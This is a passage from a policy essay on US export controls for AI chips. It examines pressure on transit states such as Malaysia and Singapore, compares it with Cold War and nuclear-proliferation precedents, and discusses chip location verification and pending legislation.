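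The case for the country rule depends more on how well the five governments enforce their laws. Malaysia's seizures can support either side, because they show both that smugglers use the country and that its customs officers look for them.

Singapore's government replied on 16 November that the country was a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law. It said it did not condone companies that used their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with American officials, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Four days earlier, the Singaporean authorities had complained more sharply that they "received limited information or assistance" from the United States when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

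If that is accurate, it seriously weakens the American case. Police in Singapore can inspect a company's offices, but they may need American records to show which chips it bought and what it promised Nvidia. Swiss prosecutors had the same trouble with the Tinner family. Malaysia's argument is weaker. Its trade minister cited the lack of a formal request as a reason not to investigate, but Malaysia could have checked its own customs records without one, and since July 2025 it has had its own permit rule to enforce.

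Malaysia has also complained of uncertainty. On 18 November Johari said that his government was asking American officials to explain the licensing requirements and the limits on services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially told him what they had to do. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, but between January 2025 and November 2026 a Malaysian investor faced a cap on chips, its cancellation, a reported draft licence requirement, and then a different requirement that took effect three days after its release.

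The exclusion for American companies gives the five countries another reason to object. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company build identical data centres in Johor for the same local customers, only the Malaysian company has to wait for licences. The US government can reply that an American parent company is easier to punish if chips disappear. That is a genuine security reason, but the risk of serving Chinese customers does not justify the difference, because the American company needs a licence to serve them too. The exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which a host government that wants its own AI industry will notice.

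### Comparison with the diversion list

The country rule closely resembles the list of "destinations of diversion concern" that BIS proposed in 2007 and Congress revived in 2010. Both give legitimate businesses in a suspect country a reason to want better enforcement. But neither the 2007 nor the 2010 version of the list ever named a country.

In 2026 Washington named five countries immediately and threatened harsher penalties. The rule's summary mentions import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under American export law for countries that tolerate evasion, but it does not describe what a government must do to get off the list. That makes it a less useful incentive than section 5(k), under which Finland and Switzerland knew the five conditions and the benefits of meeting them. Malaysia has already restricted re-exports, seized servers and acted against blacklisted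 companies, and it can't tell from the summary how much more would be enough.

The exemption for American companies is also new, and it makes the policy easier to sustain. The 2007 proposal would have hurt American exporters, who opposed it. American cloud companies can now keep building in Malaysia, where the United States is the largest foreign investor, and may gain from their competitors' delays. In 1987, IBM, Apple and other customers helped to save Toshiba from an import ban because it would have hurt them too. Malaysian data centre companies have fewer American companies with a reason to lobby for them than Toshiba had, though Nvidia still wants to sell them chips.

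The user rule has no equivalent in the diversion list, which dealt with goods moving between countries. Its closest precedent may be the conditions the United States attached to some supercomputer exports from the 1980s, which required operators to keep users from certain countries off the machines. Those conditions covered a few very expensive computers that officials had licensed one by one, whereas the user rule covers data centres everywhere, including in allied countries that need no licence to buy the chips. An operator may need a licence years after the sale because it has found a new customer.

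BIS will therefore need to know who is using the chips, and customs officers cannot provide that information. BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Teoh reports that Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent. But 49 per cent of a data centre with 10,000 H100s is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold. Unless Malaysia also makes operators disclose their users, BIS will have to rely largely on records kept by companies that earn money from the customers it wants them to refuse.

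## How AI compute differs from machine tools and centrifuges

Once Toshiba Machine's tools were in a Leningrad shipyard, it was clear who was using them. An AI chip can be used remotely, so the user of a chip in Johor may be in Shanghai, and may be a different company next month. But other differences between AI chips and machine tools or centrifuges make it easier to pressure third countries.

### Quantities, makers and ageing

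| | Propeller milling machines | Gas centrifuges | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that mattered | 8 | 1,000–2,000 for one bomb's worth of uranium a year | Tens of thousands for a leading model |
| Makers | Several firms in Japan and Western Europe | Many workshops, each making a few parts | Mostly TSMC |
| Loss of value with age | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Tracing after sale | Spies and informants | Inspectors, if the government admits them | Signals from the chip, if it is on and connected |
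| Use from another country | No | No | Yes |

The Soviet shipyard received only eight milling machines, so a government could have stopped nine out of ten such sales and still failed. Blocking just the steel rotors and bellows could have defeated Libya's order, because its million or so parts were useless without them.

AI chips fall between the two, because each chip is useful without the others and a seizure reduces the buyer's computing power roughly in proportion to the number of chips seized. Suppose a Chinese developer wants 50,000 chips for a 100-day training run, and customs officers seize a fifth of them. The remaining 40,000 would need about 125 days. Imperfect enforcement therefore delays a project somewhat but rarely stops it.

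Smuggling can still reach a useful scale. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites press reports of $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled to China during the second Trump administration. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a $300 million purchase of just over 8,000 chips for Russia. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster if one company had them all.

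Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which gives Washington an advantage it lacked in the 1980s. Norwegian police found toolmakers in four other countries that had made sales like Kongsberg's, whereas Huawei had no good substitute when TSMC stopped taking its orders. The closest modern equivalent of Toshiba's cutters is the lithography machine, which is huge, comes from very few companies and needs years of servicing. A finished chip is easier to hide and doesn't need visits from an engineer.

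Chips also lose their value faster. A centrifuge of 1960s design can still enrich uranium for a bomb, because a bomb needs no more enrichment now than it did then. But an AI developer has to keep up with competitors who are buying newer chips, and Nvidia's B200 does 2.3 times as many operations a second as the older H100. Developers who rely on smuggled chips must therefore keep ordering new ones, and each order is another chance to detect the smuggling.

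### Retaliation and the missing treaty

China can hurt third countries in ways the Soviet Union, Libya and Pakistan could not. It is a far larger trading partner than the Soviet bloc was, and it supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium. It has repeatedly restricted exports of these minerals in response to American controls. It can also punish individual companies or withhold approval for their mergers.

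Beijing has adopted something like an American re-export rule. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Beijing told South Korea not to send American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. South Korean companies that did so could lose their supply. A Korean manufacturer might therefore need Washington's permission to sell to China and Beijing's to sell to the United States.

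The United States has itself given way to this kind of pressure. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. Nvidia also wanted the reversal, so the minerals may not fully explain it. But the South Korean or Dutch government could reasonably conclude that it would find such pressure even harder to resist.

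Washington also has no treaty to cite for chip controls. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Libya and Iran did, and Security Council resolutions later required every country to control nuclear exports. No comparable rule forbids China to own computing power, and most governments want more of it. CoCom had no treaty either, but the Soviet armies nearby gave its members a reason to refuse sales.

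The lack of a treaty on AI chips probably matters more in transit states than in supplier states. France and South Korea defended a reprocessing plant by citing the rules meant to prevent proliferation, so a treaty does not settle disputes between governments. But a customs officer needs a legal reason to hold a crate. Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 provides one for chips, but Malaysia could repeal it at any time, whereas a treaty obliges its members to control nuclear goods.

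### Selling the H200 to China

Since January 2026 the United States has also been asking other countries to block chips that it may itself license for sale to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. It has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more memory.

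The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay deliveries to American customers, and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence to re-export an H200 to China from another country, or to supply one to a Chinese-owned company for a data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia might therefore get permission to ship H200s from the United States to a company in Shanghai, but a distributor in Kuala Lumpur should expect a refusal if it applies to sell the same chips to that company.

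The United States has a security reason to treat licensed and unlicensed H200s in China differently, because its officials can count and test chips that leave from American soil. But Washington can no longer tell Malaysia that any H200 in China is an unacceptable danger, only that an unlicensed one is, which sounds more like protecting a sales channel. A Malaysian minister who already resents the exemption for American data centre companies is unlikely to be convinced.

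CoCom had similar trouble with American exceptions. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder, an American company, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, the other members did too. France later excused its own milling-machine sales partly by saying that détente had been in fashion. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba had refused Soviet requests until it learned about the French sales. Better relations with Moscow would have encouraged sales anyway, but the American exceptions gave the other members an excuse.

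The benefit of the H200 policy is also doubtful. It was supposed to keep China using American chips, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, see no sign that it has slowed China's effort to replace them. They conclude that the sales help Chinese companies in the short term by making up for their shortage of computing power.

The sales may not last. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders want to include in the annual defence bill, would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's newer Blackwells, such as the B200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would then be harder for a president to trade chip licences for minerals, and American requests to other governments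 would look more like security policy.

### Two readings of CoCom

The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno warn in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that export controls widen, leak and divide allies, and that each problem makes the others worse. Controls widen because civilian technology has military uses, because presidents use them to punish unrelated behaviour, and because politicians accuse each other of being soft. A longer list of controlled items means more licences to process, and it gives allies more reason to think Washington is restricting harmless trade.

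Export controls can expand to cover widely available goods, as when the Pentagon insisted in the 1980s on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. But they also shrink. CoCom cut its embargo list by more than half between 1952 and 1958, and the second Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps before it eased the H200 policy. Rather than growing steadily, controls seem to tighten when governments are alarmed and loosen when commercial interests prevail. This still burdens allies, which have to rewrite their own rules each time.

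Lind and Mastanduno's discussion of leakage stresses what the target does with the technology it gets. Soviet industry struggled to learn from imported equipment. The managers of one chemical plant made their British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and the number of turns. Chinese companies, by contrast, learned to make solar panels and batteries so well that they now dominate both markets. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's but used fewer and less advanced chips. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the scarcity of chips may be speeding up Chinese innovation.

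DeepSeek did not show that a company could manage without fast Nvidia chips, because it trained its V3 model on them. Efficient software saves money for everyone, and a company that did so much with few chips could presumably have done more with many. Tang and Tran say that H200 sales relieve a Chinese shortage. If so, China was short of chips despite all the smuggling.

Lind and Mastanduno quote the historian Chris Miller's view that even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears", and they treat this as a disappointment. For supporters of the controls, slowing China down may be enough, even if some chips leak through. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that even this effect is unlikely to last, because developers find ways to use fewer chips, smaller models become more useful, and people will get around any single point of control.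 That argument is persuasive for everyday uses of AI, but less persuasive for the largest models, whose developers use better methods and more chips at the same time.

Galeev and Sastry study the same history and are more hopeful. They think CoCom broadly worked because the leading industrial countries met regularly and coordinated their restrictions. They also think Soviet buyers caused some of their own trouble by coordinating poorly. A truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer, often through different intelligence agencies. Chinese companies and local governments have also hoarded chips inefficiently, but Beijing is trying to coordinate its provinces better. Galeev and Sastry add that China can recruit engineers from ASML and TSMC, which the Soviet Union could rarely do.

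They want more multilateral enforcement, but Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal successor to CoCom because it would make countries choose between Washington and Beijing. South Korea might refuse to join, and the United States would then be tempted to punish it. The disagreement is about whether allies would do more if they helped write the rules. The Dutch joined an American chip initiative but rejected the MATCH Act, so they seem to care a great deal about how Washington asks, though that doesn't show they would vote for a control list as long as Washington's.

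Galeev and Sastry's other main lesson is that governments need to know where controlled goods are. They think CoCom often failed because it lost track of equipment after it left the factory, so they support a registry of who holds each AI chip. Tracking would have exposed the missing VAX computers and the centrifuge parts that went from Dubai to Libya, but not Toshiba Machine, which sent its machines to Leningrad as declared and lied about the model and the customer.

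### Checking where a chip is

Equipment can still go missing. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. American officials have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. Each device helps investigators follow one crate until someone opens it and finds the device.

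A chip could instead help prove its own location. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore received the reply after four milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 kilometres and could not be in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away.

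A smuggler can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but he can't make the reply arrive early. To fake a location, he would have to extract the key and let another device answer. He could also disconnect the chip. An investigator would then know that it had stopped replying, but not whether it was in Shenzhen, in storage or broken.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that location checks are feasible and fairly cheap with software alone. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that the government could introduce in about a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It recommends timed signals backed by physical inspections, and predicts that these would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it calls the cost "non-trivial"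 and argues that the method's serious limits have received too little attention in the debate.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Johor from Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a more basic objection, that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can therefore help with transit states, where the danger is that chips will leave, but they do little about customers who use chips in a host state over the internet.

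They would also reduce what Washington has to ask of transit states. Malaysian customs would not need to search every airport warehouse if BIS could give them the serial numbers of chips that had stopped responding. Someone would still have to visit the data centre, with the host government's permission. Buyers may also dislike built-in controls, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether they would damage global trust in American technology.

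Nvidia has started monitoring its chips abroad without a law requiring it to. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts. The tool covers 100,000 chips, while the Emirates' draft agreement allowed for up to 500,000 a year.

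The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account, but its announcement less than three weeks later makes that account much easier to believe.

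The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose regular inspections or inventories instead of requiring location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be a surprise, because a company expecting one could move incriminating equipment beforehand. This criticism is sound, especially for servers small enough to move in a van.

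On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the bills needed from the lawmakers negotiating the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

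### From sale to changed law

Pressure on third countries has often worked only after a scandal. The historical cases show how long this can take.

| Case | Sale or first known shipment | Public exposure | New law | Time to exposure | Exposure to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, Japan | 1981 | Late April 1987 | 4 September 1987 | About 6 years | Just over 4 months |
| Khan's factory, Malaysia | 2001 | February 2004 | 2010 | 2–3 years | About 6 years |
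| Khan's shipments, Dubai | 1994–95 | February 2004 | August 2007 | About 9 years | About 3½ years |

The United States knew earlier than the dates suggest. It had evidence against Toshiba Machine about a year before the newspapers did, and the CIA had long been watching Khan. The delay still mattered, whatever the reason for it, because buyers kept receiving goods during that time.

Japan changed its law quickly because it already had a licensing ministry and only needed to give it stronger powers. Malaysia had to build a system from almost nothing, but that system allowed it to act in 2025. It used its 2010 law to require permits for AI chips about five months after Singapore charged three men over diverted servers. The United States was slower to restrict server rentals. Its rule came 17 months after The Wall Street Journal reported, in June 2025, on Chinese engineers using rented servers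 in Malaysia.

Current forecasts of AI progress leave less time than that. The November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, says that all its contributors expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65 per cent. If they are right, an illegal sale made today and exposed as slowly as Toshiba Machine's would come to light about five years too late.

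Rehman raises the same objection to the Chip Security Act. The House committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms. If the bill becomes law this month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer after that, so many older chips might never report their location. Chips that reach China in 2026 would still be useful in 2027, so their ageing would not help much.

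On such a short schedule, pressure on companies is more promising than pressure on governments, because companies can act without waiting for a parliament. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders the same month Washington changed the rule in 2020, and reports that Nvidia had halted shipments to South-East Asia came ten days after the November 2026 rule. But China can also retaliate quickly by withholding minerals, and it would have more reason to do so if its leaders believed the same forecasts.

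The forecasts may be badly wrong. Before the November update, even the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029, and forecasts that changed so much in one update could change back. If progress takes 10 or 15 years, transit states will have time to train customs officers, BIS will have time to build a registry, and prosecutions will have time to deter other smugglers. A longer contest makes these slower methods more valuable, but it also raises the risk that allies will lose patience and that China will learn to make its own chips.

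Even pressure that works quickly can only limit how much computing power a rival's AI project adds. Malaysia cannot retrieve a chip that is already in Inner Mongolia. Access to rented chips is easier to withdraw, since a data centre in Johor can disconnect a Chinese customer within a day, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Driving those customers away altogether has a drawback, because neither Malaysia nor the United States can cut off any that turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead.
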